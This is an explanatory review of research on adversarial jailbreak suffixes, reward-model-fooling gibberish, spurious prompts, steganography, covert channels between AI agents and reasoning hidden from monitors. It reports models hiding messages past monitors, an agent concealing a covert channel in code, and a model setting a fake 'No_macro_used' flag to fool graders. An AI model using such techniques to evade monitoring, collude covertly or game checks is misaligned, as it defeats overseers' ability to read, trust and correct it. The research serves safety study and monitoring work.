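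Later research has found that transfer is uneven. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) produced 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions on each of four small models. Some suffixes failed on the question they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes made for Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked better on Qwen than suffixes made for Qwen did on Llama.

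Attacks seem to have become harder to transfer to leading models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested prompt injections against agents that could send emails and make payments. Attacks optimised on a small open model such as Qwen3-4B also worked on new tasks for that model, but did not transfer to GPT-5. This result is not directly comparable with those from 2023, because making an agent carry out a particular action is harder than making a chatbot answer a question.

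On Qwen3-4B, injections that GPT-5 wrote and revised as readable commands succeeded in 45.2 per cent of trials, compared with 24.1 per cent for the noise produced by a search that changes one token at a time. An attacker who does not mind people understanding the text may therefore do better with plain English.

### Scrambled text that models can answer questions about

If a jumbled string means something, it should be possible to say what. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, turn this into a definition that an experiment can test. A scrambled text S′ is equivalent to a plain text S if a model that receives S′ and an instruction to translate it produces S. Their search therefore has a different target from the search for suffixes. It looks for the scrambled text that makes the original most probable as a translation:

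maximise the sum of log P(S | S′, instruction to translate)

The sum runs over two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and several wordings of the instruction. Each search starts with the plain sentence's words in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them, then replaces one token at a time.

Duan and colleagues gave the results to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions about them in plain English. One task used facts about invented people and companies, so the models could not answer from memory. The other used 100 easy school mathematics problems. For comparison, the models also received the original texts and the shuffled ones the search had started from.

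| Version of the text | Invented facts | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Scrambled by the search | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled, with symbols added | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The figures are the average share of questions the five models answered correctly. The search used none of these five models, so the scrambled text cannot depend entirely on a quirk of Mistral or Vicuna.

People may still be able to make some sense of a scrambled problem, because many of the original words remain. One problem is about someone who collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The scrambled version contains "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all three numbers, mixed with pieces of code and unrelated words. A patient person who knew the question was about the total number of arms might pick out the numbers and work out that 7 × 5 + 14 = 49.

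The shuffled text contains every original word, so it helps to measure how much the visible words matter. It scored about two-thirds as high as the scrambled text on the invented facts and half as high on the mathematics. Visible words may therefore explain a large part of the result, but they do not explain the 26 percentage points the search added on one task or the 27 it added on the other. The search must have put the words in a more helpful order or surrounded them with helpful tokens.

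Some of those tokens are ordinary words in other languages. A sentence about a company's new sustainable packaging initiative lost "new" and "packaging" but gained "nouvelles", French for "new", and "packstoff", German for packaging material. A reader who knew both languages could recover some of the meaning.

Duan and colleagues also tried keeping only the most influential 70 per cent of the original text. Four models scored 0.12 to 0.25 on the mathematics problems with this shortened text, much lower than their 0.41 to 0.75 with the scrambled text. But shortening the starfish problem removed the number 14, which made it impossible to solve, so the shuffled text is a fairer comparison.

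The translations were often inexact. When a model translated the scrambled texts back, 56 per cent of the invented facts and 66 per cent of the mathematics problems came out word for word. The results were much worse when the researchers barred the search from using any of the original words, which they acknowledge as a limitation. So far they have found a way to hide a sentence in noise that models can partly remove, which falls short of a separate language.

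Their analysis of one model, Llama-3-8B, supports this description. They removed tokens one at a time and measured how much the model's internal state changed. Removing tokens from the original sentence changed it most, and removing the others had little effect. As the model processed the question, its internal state also moved closer to the state produced by the plain sentence. The question seems to help the model work out how the words fit together, as it would help a person.

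The researchers then took 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, scrambled the instructions and left the answers in plain English. They fine-tuned three models on this material and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on the unscrambled instructions. The models trained on scrambled instructions had an average win rate of 49.7 per cent, where 50 would be a tie.

This result alone doesn't show that the models understood the instructions, because they could have learned a good deal from the answers. On a second benchmark, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.605 after training on either plain or scrambled instructions, and 0.582 after training with the instructions left blank. The scores of the larger Llama-3-70B are better evidence. It scored 0.760 with plain instructions, 0.748 with scrambled ones and 0.631 with none, so the scrambled instructions must have supplied something useful.

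Models can also get better at reading such text. After training on scrambled mathematics problems, four models solved 32 per cent of new ones on average, compared with 21 per cent after training on the plain versions. As with the Sun and Moon code for coin flips, how much a string means to a model may depend on the model's training.

### Suffixes that crowd out the request

The suffixes that overcome refusals seem to work differently. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines why some of them work on many requests and others on few. Its explanation involves attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In each layer, attention gives every token a list of numbers, computed by adding contributions from that token and the ones before it.

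Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the user's message to show that the reply comes next. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the information reaching the last of these markers came from the suffix:

suffix's share = (suffix's contribution · total) ÷ (total · total)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose the total is (4, 2), with (3, 2) coming from the suffix and (1, 0) from everything else. The suffix's share is (4 × 3 + 2 × 2) ÷ (4 × 4 + 2 × 2) = 16 ÷ 20, or 80 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent for everything else. Real lists are far longer, but the shares still add up to 100 per cent.

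Adversarial suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the markers as other additions to a request did, including historical facts, style instructions and handwritten demands to comply. In some layers, the suffixes accounted for nearly all of the total contribution. The harmful request contributed almost nothing from the early layers onwards, so the markers held little information about it when the model began its answer.

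Two experiments tested whether this causes the attack to succeed. When the researchers blocked attention between the suffix and the markers, nearly every previously successful attack failed. When they copied the attention results at the markers from a successful attack into a failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Blocking the same connection usually made attacks fail even when the researchers had already written an agreeable opening for the model, so the suffix does more than prompt that opening.

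Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have a larger share. The correlation was moderate, at 0.55 in one of the layers where it was strongest, so other things must matter too. The researchers also built a defence that takes the strongest 1 per cent of the attention flowing from the user's message to the markers and cuts it to a tenth of its strength. On three small models, the attacks' success rate fell from 60 per cent to between 9 and 24 per cent, while scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most about 2 percentage points. All the suffixes came from the search that Zou and colleagues introduced, and other kinds of attack may work differently.

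Ball and colleagues describe what may be another part of the same process. They averaged a model's internal state over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is called the refusal direction, because adding it to the model's state makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes refusals less common. Their measure of a suffix's effect is how far it moves a request back along this direction:

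push = position without the suffix − position with the suffix

Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on new requests. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the one used to find the suffix explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in every model. A suffix that carried a message about the original request should have worked best on similar ones.

That does not rule out a more general message, such as "agree to whatever comes before this", which would also work on unrelated requests. But a written demand to comply has the same meaning, and it did not dominate the markers as the suffixes did. A general message should also carry over to other models, as much of the scrambled text did, but many suffixes work on one model and fail on another. A suffix is therefore more likely to weaken the model's response to the request than to give the model a coded command.

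Random characters did not have this effect. Each suffix comes from a long search for the few strings that disturb a particular model in a particular way.

### Readable prompts with unexpected effects

Even when a string is in ordinary English, people may not be able to tell from reading it how it will affect a model. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts in ordinary English that had nothing to do with the model's task. One model wrote candidates about personas, rituals and tone of voice. A filter rejected any that used words connected with the task, such as "number" for mathematics or "patient" for medicine. The program kept the prompts that worked best and had that model write variations on them.

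With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B answered 73 per cent of questions correctly on average across seven benchmarks. The best of the general techniques, such as telling the model to work step by step, reached 60 per cent, and a program that wrote prompts for each task reached 68 per cent. For three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts did slightly worse than the best alternative.

Other prompts steered the model towards a particular answer. On a set of difficult science questions, one type made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.2 per cent when the prompt told it to pick the first answer. A person who checked the system prompt would find no such instruction, though the prompts' themes did have to do with being first. Batorski and colleagues compared the prompts with descriptions of the tasks and found no more similarity than with random text, but that comparison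 would not detect a hint about the position of the answer.

They also replaced the prompts with gibberish, keeping only enough English to specify the form of the answer. On the science questions, Qwen3.5-27B was right 55 per cent of the time with gibberish and 54 per cent with readable prompts. But gibberish made it choose option A only 57 per cent of the time. Readable words therefore seem necessary for conveying a specific preference but not for improving accuracy.

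Both kinds of prompt contained instructions about the form of the answer, which may explain part of the improvement in accuracy. A prompt found for medical questions with one model reduced another model's score on school mathematics to 0.1 per cent. The score was so low for easy problems that the model had probably begun answering in the wrong form, for example with a letter instead of a number. Most of the prompts transferred poorly to other models and tasks, although a single prompt could help one model on all seven benchmarks.

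Steering also had limits. For example, an arbitrary rule about numbers is hard to suggest without stating it. When the goal was to make Qwen3.5-27B always answer with a prime number, the irrelevant prompts worked 15 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for a direct instruction.

### Gibberish that earns high marks

Reinforcement learning often scores answers with a reward model, a language model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for nonsense that would score well with a reward model that had ranked first on a public benchmark.

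The reward model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5. Two versions of the search produced gibberish that averaged 33.6 and 43.8, and in the second version all 800 samples scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so strangeness alone does not explain the gibberish's high scores. A second reward model, based on Qwen instead of Llama, had the same weakness.

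The high scores do not seem to come from words or phrases that suggest a good answer. Zhang and colleagues cut some of the gibberish to different lengths and scored each piece. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and even at 1,792 tokens the average was only about 7. Adding the last 256 tokens raised it above 30. If particular phrases had produced the high scores, the average should have risen more steadily as those phrases accumulated.

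People can tell at once that these answers are nonsense, but during training they read only a small sample of what a model writes, if any. A model that discovered such a string could be rewarded for it thousands of times. Developers usually limit this risk by penalising a model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, but the researchers switched off that penalty for their search. The result shows that a reward model will accept such strings, but not how often ordinary training would lead a model to find them.

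### Which strings mean something

The scrambled sentences are the strongest candidates for having a meaning. People can write down what each one is supposed to mean, ask a model about it and mark the answers, and models that had no part in making the text do much better than the shuffled words alone would allow. The meaning is partial, and much of it comes from words that a person could also find. The harmless prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues analysed are weaker candidates, since only the keywords, and not the fillers, contribute something recognisable.

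Disturbance better explains the suffixes that overcome refusals and the gibberish that reward models score highly. Nobody has a translation for these strings, and their effects depend heavily on the model. Neither explanation covers all the irrelevant system prompts. A prompt that improves accuracy need not mean anything related to the task, but one that makes a model choose the first option seems to depend on what its words suggest.

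The difference affects how a person can investigate such a string. If it is a scrambled sentence, asking several models to translate it may reveal its contents. For a suffix, a translation would be a guess, and a better test is to run the same request with and without the suffix and compare the answers. An irrelevant system prompt needs the same test, but a reader has less reason to try it because every sentence makes sense.

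## Hidden messages inside innocent text

A friendly letter that carries a second message, like an irrelevant system prompt, doesn't make an ordinary reader suspicious. But the letter's sender chose a definite message, and a receiver who knows how to find it can recover it. We can therefore calculate how much information such a letter can carry and how likely a suspicious reader is to notice the hidden message.

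### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons began the scientific study of steganography in 1983 with a story about two prisoners. In the version in *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002), Alice and Bob want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a channel that the warden watches. If the warden finds an encrypted message or a code, both prisoners go into solitary confinement, so they need messages that the warden will take for ordinary conversation.

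The ordinary-looking message is called the cover text. Alice and Bob share a secret key, such as a long random number. The theory assumes that the warden knows everything about their method except the key. The capacity of a cover text is how many bits of hidden information it can carry without looking different from ordinary text. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

When two AI agents exchange messages, the sender is in Alice's position, the receiver in Bob's and the monitor in the warden's.

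### How much a letter can carry

Suppose Alice writes to Bob about the prison garden, and at three points she can choose between two wordings she normally uses equally often. The letter has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely versions. If she and Bob have agreed on what each version means, she can tell him one of eight things by choosing a version, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The warden can't tell from the wording whether the letter hides a message, because every version is as likely as it would be if Alice had nothing to hide.

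People rarely use two alternative wordings equally often. Suppose Alice normally uses one of them 90 per cent of the time. To send a full bit with each choice, she would have to use each wording half the time, and a warden who knew her earlier letters might notice the change.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's problem as a statistical test between two explanations of a text. P_C gives the probability of each text when Alice is innocent, and P_S gives its probability when she is hiding messages. A system meets Cachin's criterion if the divergence between the two is at most a small number ε:

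D(P_C ‖ P_S) = sum of P_C(x) · log₂ (P_C(x) ÷ P_S(x)) ≤ ε

The sum runs over every text x that Alice might send. If the two sets of probabilities are identical, D is zero, the warden can only guess, and Cachin calls the system perfectly secure. If ε is 0.01 and the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, a text with a hidden message gets through at least 99.3 per cent of the time.

For a choice that Alice has forced from 90 per cent to 50, the divergence is far larger:

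D = 0.9 · log₂ (0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 · log₂ (0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

A warden needs little text to exploit it. The warden could read twenty such choices and accuse Alice if the rarer wording appears at least five times. This rule would wrongly accuse an innocent Alice about 4 per cent of the time and miss a guilty one only 0.6 per cent of the time. In the long run, for a fixed rate of false accusations, each further choice multiplies the chance of missing a guilty Alice by about 2^−0.53, or 0.69.

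To stay unnoticed, Alice has to keep to her usual 90 per cent, which limits each choice to its entropy:

H = −0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Alice would need at least seven such choices to send the three bits that three even choices could carry. The 0.47 and the 0.53 add up to one because the entropy of a choice and its divergence from an even split always add up to the capacity of an even choice, as Cachin notes. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) presents a perfectly secure method that lets Alice hide almost as many bits as the text's entropy, provided that the text is long enough and each item in the source depends only on a limited number of earlier ones.

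The criterion's usefulness depends on how accurately ordinary text is described. Cachin points out that a message encrypted with random digits is perfectly secure if the prisoners normally send each other random digits, but no warden would let them do that.

### What the theorems prove

Cachin's warden has unlimited computing power, while Hopper and colleagues consider one who has to finish the analysis in a practical amount of time. Their warden may study any number of samples of ordinary text and may even choose the messages that Alice hides. A system is secure if such a warden still can't do meaningfully better than guessing.

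Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions exist. A computer can calculate these functions easily but cannot feasibly reverse them, and ordinary encryption also depends on them. For one half of the proof, they described a system and showed that any warden who could detect its messages could also break the cryptography inside it. The other half follows because a secure steganographic system is also a way of encrypting messages, and earlier work had shown that encryption of this kind requires one-way functions.

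The proof assumes that Alice can draw independent samples of ordinary text at will. Hopper and colleagues call this assumption the weakest point of all their constructions, since a person who has just written one reply to a letter can't write a second that is independent of the first.

A language model can be used to hide messages in ordinary-looking text because its next-token probabilities are explicit and anyone with the same model can recompute them. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) says generative models make provably secure methods feasible for this reason, and adds that the spread of machine-written text makes the output of these methods less conspicuous. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) calls language models the best way known to approximate human communication, and compares its method with seven recent ones.

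In 2023 Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed that achieving perfect security is equivalent to solving a coupling problem. A coupling pairs encrypted messages with ordinary texts so that each text appears exactly as often as the model would normally produce it. D is therefore zero, but someone with the key can recover the message from the text. The best coupling leaves the receiver with the least uncertainty and so carries the most information. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that the method is slow with a full-sized vocabulary and that some bits are decoded incorrectly. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) also measured decoding errors for couplings of this type, using 100-token texts from the early model GPT-2.

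"Perfect" here means that the text matches what a particular model would have written. The theorem therefore suits AI agents better than people, because an agent that already writes all its messages with that model would not attract attention, while a prisoner whose letters suddenly read like GPT-2 still would.

### Which conditions language models meet

The guarantees depend on a shared secret, accurate knowledge of ordinary text, enough free choice in the wording, and a warden who reads the messages without changing them.

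A model's own probabilities describe its ordinary output exactly, but the model can't pause while writing to run a long calculation on them. Tools remove this obstacle. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 to build a covert channel and let it run programs and read the probabilities of a small second model. Claude built a working system from a research paper. It found the paper on the web when the researchers withheld it, and installed a second model when they didn't provide one.

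In another test, Opus 4.6 hid the system inside the code of an existing group of agents, and a monitor running the same model did not detect it. The attempt failed only when the researchers gave the agent an innocuous task and put the real request in the paper as a prompt injection. They ran very few trials, and their monitors could see the agent's messages but not its tool use, which would have shown it writing the program.

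The warden also has trouble getting accurate knowledge. An overseer often can't calculate D for a chain of thought because, as Anwar and colleagues pointed out, there is no stock of innocent reasoning to compare it with.

According to *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025), modern models typically write low-entropy text, in which the next token is easy to predict, and this limits how much hidden information the text can carry. If one token has a probability of 99 per cent and a single alternative has the other 1 per cent, the choice between them carries about 0.08 bits. A hundred such choices carry about 8 bits, enough for a single character. Hopper and colleagues require that no continuation have a probability of half or more. A whole sentence can meet that condition even when a single word does not, so an agent that sends thousands of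 messages has many sentences that could carry hidden information.

### Messages sent by an agreed method

Researchers can supply the shared secret by telling the sender and the receiver which method to use. Zolkowski and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could pass hidden messages this way, and later experiments have measured how easily they do it.

Schulz and colleagues gave eight models ten numbers to hide in the first sentence or two of an answer to an ordinary question. Each number had one of five values, so the message held about 23 bits, or three characters. GPT-5-mini, acting as the monitor, rated how suspicious each answer looked. Several combinations of model and method were accurate and inconspicuous, and GPT-5.5 needed only a description of the task, with no examples. With reinforcement learning, a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, became almost perfect within about a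 hundred training steps. Six models that learned from worked examples took 300 to 2,100 steps to reach 95 per cent accuracy.

The eight models did not include Claude, because Claude models often refused to try, and a refusal doesn't show whether a model could do the task. Training pressure can also lead models to hide messages. Schulz and colleagues cite an experiment in which this behavior emerged during reinforcement learning against a monitor.

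Most studies count a message as sent only if the receiver recovers it, which confuses the sender's ability to hide a message with the receiver's ability to find it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* by checking 7,200 texts with both a program and a receiving model. In 168 texts, the program recovered a message that the model had missed. One receiver's failure to find a message is therefore weak evidence that a text is innocent.

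Receiving models also differed widely in how many messages they recovered. On the same 158 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Gemini had written all but five of the texts, which may have helped it. But much of the gap arose because the other models didn't know where to look for the message. On another set of 72 texts, instructions for extracting it raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30.

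The senders sometimes departed from their instructions. In 706 texts, 675 of them Gemini's, the program found the message in a pattern that the instructions had not spelled out. A monitor that knew the instructions and searched only for the obvious result would have missed these messages.

High recovery scores can overstate how accurately a receiver reads hidden messages. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that the hidden message changed by one letter. Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the edited one four times. It had no access to the original texts, so it was presumably correcting what looked like a spelling mistake. When the researchers replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

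### Agreement without a meeting

Two copies of one model have the same weights, so they might settle on the same method of hiding messages without discussing it first. Similarly, two people who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place can find each other by both going to the best-known landmark.

Rippin and colleagues tested this by asking Anthropic models to plan a covert channel with a partner they could not consult. They collected 100 plans from each model in each of eight settings and calculated how often two plans would match. An invented case shows the arithmetic. If 60 of 100 plans use one family of methods and 40 use another, the chance that two plans share a family is

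(60 × 59 + 40 × 39) ÷ (100 × 99) ≈ 52 per cent

If the partners must also match on five details, and any two plans agree on each detail half the time, the chance of complete agreement falls to 0.52 × 0.5⁵, or 1.6 per cent. The real plans similarly often agreed on the family and on many of the details, but almost never on everything. No model reached complete agreement on an undetectable method in any setting. Rippin and colleagues conclude that coordination now limits covert communication more than technical knowledge does. However, the planners had no tools, and a sample of 100 can miss rare matches.

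A convention that every copy shares is also a poor key, because a monitor running on the same model may share it. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked fresh copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to match four secret values with four sentences about the weather. Senders and receivers independently preferred the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. A receiver could therefore read messages from a sender it had never dealt with, and a third copy acting as warden presumably could have too.

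Agents can get a better key from experience. In the main experiment, a sender knew which of four network connections was malicious but had been told to keep this confidential. Each round, it summarized the same public report for a second agent, which then chose a connection to block. Both agents learned whether the choice was right, and the team scored when it was, so the sender's goal conflicted with its instructions. A monitor compared every summary with the report and rejected unsupported statements and apparent codes. Each game lasted 60 rounds, the models' weights did not change, and nobody gave the agents a code.

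| Sender (receiver always GPT-5.6 Sol) | Summaries the monitor let through | Correct choices after 60 rounds | Correct choices with a standard reply instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 36.9% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 3.8% | 25.6% |

Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Sonnet scored below that because rejected summaries counted as failures.

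In Sol's games, the wording of the summaries carried the message. When the researchers swapped in a summary written for a different connection, the receiver chose that different connection in all 160 tests. Some summaries for different connections differed only in the phrasing of one clause. A copy of the receiver with no memory of earlier rounds did little better than chance with the same summaries. The monitor presumably would have done about the same, since it judged each summary on its own. With memory of only the last eight rounds, the receiver was about 96 per cent accurate.

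The channel carries little information. A choice among four connections conveys two bits, so even a perfect game of 60 rounds could pass on only 120 bits, or about 15 characters. That is too little for a document but enough for a password or a series of yes-or-no decisions. Someone who keeps old messages could also learn a secret from them that nobody extracted when they arrived. In a simpler version of the game, Dineen and colleagues worked out the sender's patterns from its final messages and then decoded messages from the fourth round better than the receiver had at the time.

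### A warden who rewrites

The guarantees don't cover a warden who changes the text. Hopper and colleagues acknowledge that a warden who replaced every message with a fresh one would destroy anything hidden in it. Their methods survive only limited interference, such as edits that leave most short stretches of the text intact. Wartime censors interfered more heavily. In one story from the Second World War, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply asked whether father was dead or deceased.

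Dineen and colleagues had another copy of Sol rewrite the final summaries from the ten Sol games. The receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8 to 45 per cent, still well above chance. They then ran three new games with rewriting from the first round. The agents learned more slowly but finished at 75, 87.5 and 87.5 per cent, compared with 100 per cent in matching games without rewriting. Different wordings probably led to different but fairly predictable rewrites, which the receiver learned to read. Rewriting removes a message completely only if no trace of the sender's choices remains. Even a rewriter that discarded all the original phrasing would normally preserve the sender's choice of which facts to mention.

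Rewriting can also distort honest messages. Some of the rewritten summaries changed the facts, for example by describing available logs as under active review. An overseer might therefore prefer to rewrite only the messages that a detector flags. *StegoGuard-LM* (2026) compared that policy with rewriting everything and found that it gave much less protection. Selective rewriting misses any message the detector doesn't flag, and a good cover text keeps a message from being flagged.

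## Reasoning written in a form its overseers cannot follow

A model can write a hidden message to itself. It can write down an intermediate result in its chain of thought at one step and use it at the next. If the overseer can't read that result, they can't follow the reasoning that depends on it. But an overseer can also lose track of a model's reasoning when the model hides nothing, and the remedies differ from case to case.

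### Four kinds of gap

Suppose an agent that allocates lanes at Millbrook Pool is told to treat all the swimming clubs equally but favours one of them. It might leave its reason out of the text and write only that lane 3 is free at eight and that the club has asked for it. Both statements are true, and even a careful reader could not detect the favouritism from them.

The agent's wording might instead have drifted from ordinary language during training, so that it writes "glimmer" where a person would write "give priority to". Its reasoning then includes the line "club B, so glimmer lane 3". Nobody chose the word to hide anything, and an overseer who has read enough of the agent's work might guess what it means.

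In encoded reasoning, the agent works out the week's timetable in rows of unconnected words, each standing for a club and an hour. The overseer can see that the text is unreadable. In a simple real case, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track coin flips with "Sun" and "Moon".

In steganographic reasoning, for example, an agent that books swimming lanes writes a sensible paragraph about water temperature, encodes in its phrasing which club has had which lane, and uses that record to decide the next booking. This differs from passing a ready-made message because the agent uses the hidden text to reach its decision.

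| | Where the reasoning is | What an overseer notices | What rewording the text does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Not in the text | Nothing | Nothing |
| Drifted wording | In the text, in odd words | The odd words | Clarifies the reasoning or loses part of it |
| Encoded reasoning | In the text, in a code | Text that makes no sense | Breaks the reasoning, unless the rewriter knows the code |
| Steganographic reasoning | In the text, under another subject | Nothing | Breaks the reasoning, if the phrasing carries it |

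Drifted wording gradually becomes encoded reasoning as more of the words lose their usual meaning. Leaving something out is more clearly distinct from hiding it in the text, because omitted content can't be decoded.

It is easy to find real models that leave things out of their written reasoning. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a training task in which the model was not supposed to use macros. The model used them anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to "True", to fool the automatic checks. Its written reasoning didn't mention the grader. Anthropic had to examine the model's internal activity to find signs that the grader had influenced it.

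### Why long tasks need written steps

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the results of the previous layer. This limits how many steps it can carry out in one pass when each depends on the one before. To carry out a longer chain, the model has to write something down and continue from it in a later pass.

Some long tasks don't have to be worked through one step at a time. Schulz and colleagues used two kinds of task that show the difference. In the first, the model follows a series of instructions to keep or flip a two-valued setting, such as a coin. The model can process the whole list at once, because whether the setting ends up changed depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. In the second, a ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges the cups, and the model has to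 say where the ball is. Counting the moves doesn't help, because a swap followed by a rotation can leave the ball somewhere different from the same two moves in the opposite order. If a standard conjecture in computer science is right, a model of fixed size can follow this game for only a limited number of moves unless it writes out its reasoning.

An invented case gives an idea of how much a model would have to hide. Suppose a model can follow three moves in one pass, and the game has 24. It needs

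24 ÷ 3 = 8 passes

and so has to write down the ball's position at least seven times before it answers. Each position is one of five, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, or about 16 bits altogether. A model reasoning openly writes "cup 4" and goes on. A model reasoning steganographically has to fit the same 16 bits into a text about something else, in the right order, and recover each position before it can work out the next. Real models have no such neat limit, but a harder task still means more intermediate results to hide.

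This is why Schulz and colleagues treat missing steps as evidence that a model is not doing a task. The strength of that evidence depends on how accurately the overseer estimates what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and what models can do this way keeps changing.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One measure uses mathematics problems, rated by how long a strong competition student would need. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems of about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Both times are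 estimates, and scheming against an overseer may need a different kind of thinking from competition mathematics. But an overseer can no longer safely conclude that a model hasn't solved a 20-minute problem because it wrote no working.

### Training models to reason in hiding

Nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a model that a company has released. Schulz and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Current training may put too little direct pressure on the chain of thought for models to gain anything by hiding information there, models may have too little control over what they write in it, or steganographic reasoning may be hard to learn. Their experiments, published in September 2026, test the last explanation.

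To set aside the question of control, the researchers switched off the models' chain of thought and had them do the hidden work in their answers. Each model received an ordinary request, a hidden computation, and a rule for recording the computation's running result in its answer. It put the final result on a separate last line, which the researchers removed before showing the answer to the monitor, GPT-5-mini.

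Two other conditions tested parts of the skill separately. In steganographic messaging, the model received the numbers and only had to hide them. In encoded reasoning, it did the computation in openly unreadable text, without also having to answer an ordinary request. The researchers also measured how often the models got the computation right without writing anything, to check whether the hidden reasoning improved on that baseline.

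The researchers first gave eight models only instructions and examples. When the models had to compute values and hide them at the same time, they recorded the first few correctly and guessed the rest. They probably worked out those first values internally before writing them down, which means they were hiding a message rather than reasoning through the hidden text. In the shell game, no model found the ball more often with hidden reasoning than without writing anything out. GPT-5.5 did benefit from encoded reasoning, but more examples never taught it to use hidden reasoning.

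Reinforcement learning gave the same order. Qwen3.6-35B, which needed about a hundred training steps for messaging, learned encoded reasoning almost at once. Its steganographic reasoning stalled. At the last check, after 760 steps, it was recording 69 per cent of the values correctly in a computation of five keep-or-flip instructions. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so this looks like partial success. But the model was right about the first value and close to guessing from the third onwards. A model that always got two values right and guessed the other three would score

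(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 70 per cent

The 69 per cent therefore reflects what the model could do without the help of written reasoning. The need to avoid suspicion doesn't explain the failure either, because the researchers also reduced the reward for suspicious text in the messaging runs. Letting the model invent its own method of hiding its reasoning didn't help.

A model can fail at reinforcement learning because it never produces the right behaviour by chance. Fine-tuning on worked examples avoids this problem, and some models did learn this way. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to record 95 per cent of the values correctly. In the sum task, the model keeps a running total that returns to zero whenever it reaches three, so guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the shell game.

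| Model | Sum: messaging | Sum: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | 40% correct at 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | 39% correct at 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | 52% correct at 21,000 | 1,900 | 50% correct at 19,000 |
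| Inkling | 1,000 | 36% correct at 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

When models learned steganographic reasoning, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they did for messaging. Every model learned encoded reasoning in fewer than 200 steps. Five of the eleven attempts at steganographic reasoning failed, but two of those failures are weak evidence that the models couldn't learn it, because the researchers stopped training Qwen on the shell game and Inkling on the sum after only twice the messaging budget. Qwen had needed twenty times that budget to learn the sum.

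### The task that made it easy

The results changed when the visible task was to try several ways of packing items of different weights and report the best. It doesn't matter much which combinations the model tries, so its choice can carry information without making the answer worse.

GPT-5.5 could do this task without training. The hidden computation was now 24 keep-or-flip instructions long, and GPT-5.5 got it right 92 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, it was right 46 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The researchers also prompted eight other models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and none could do the task. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B went from guessing to recording a nine-step computation perfectly within about 20 training steps.

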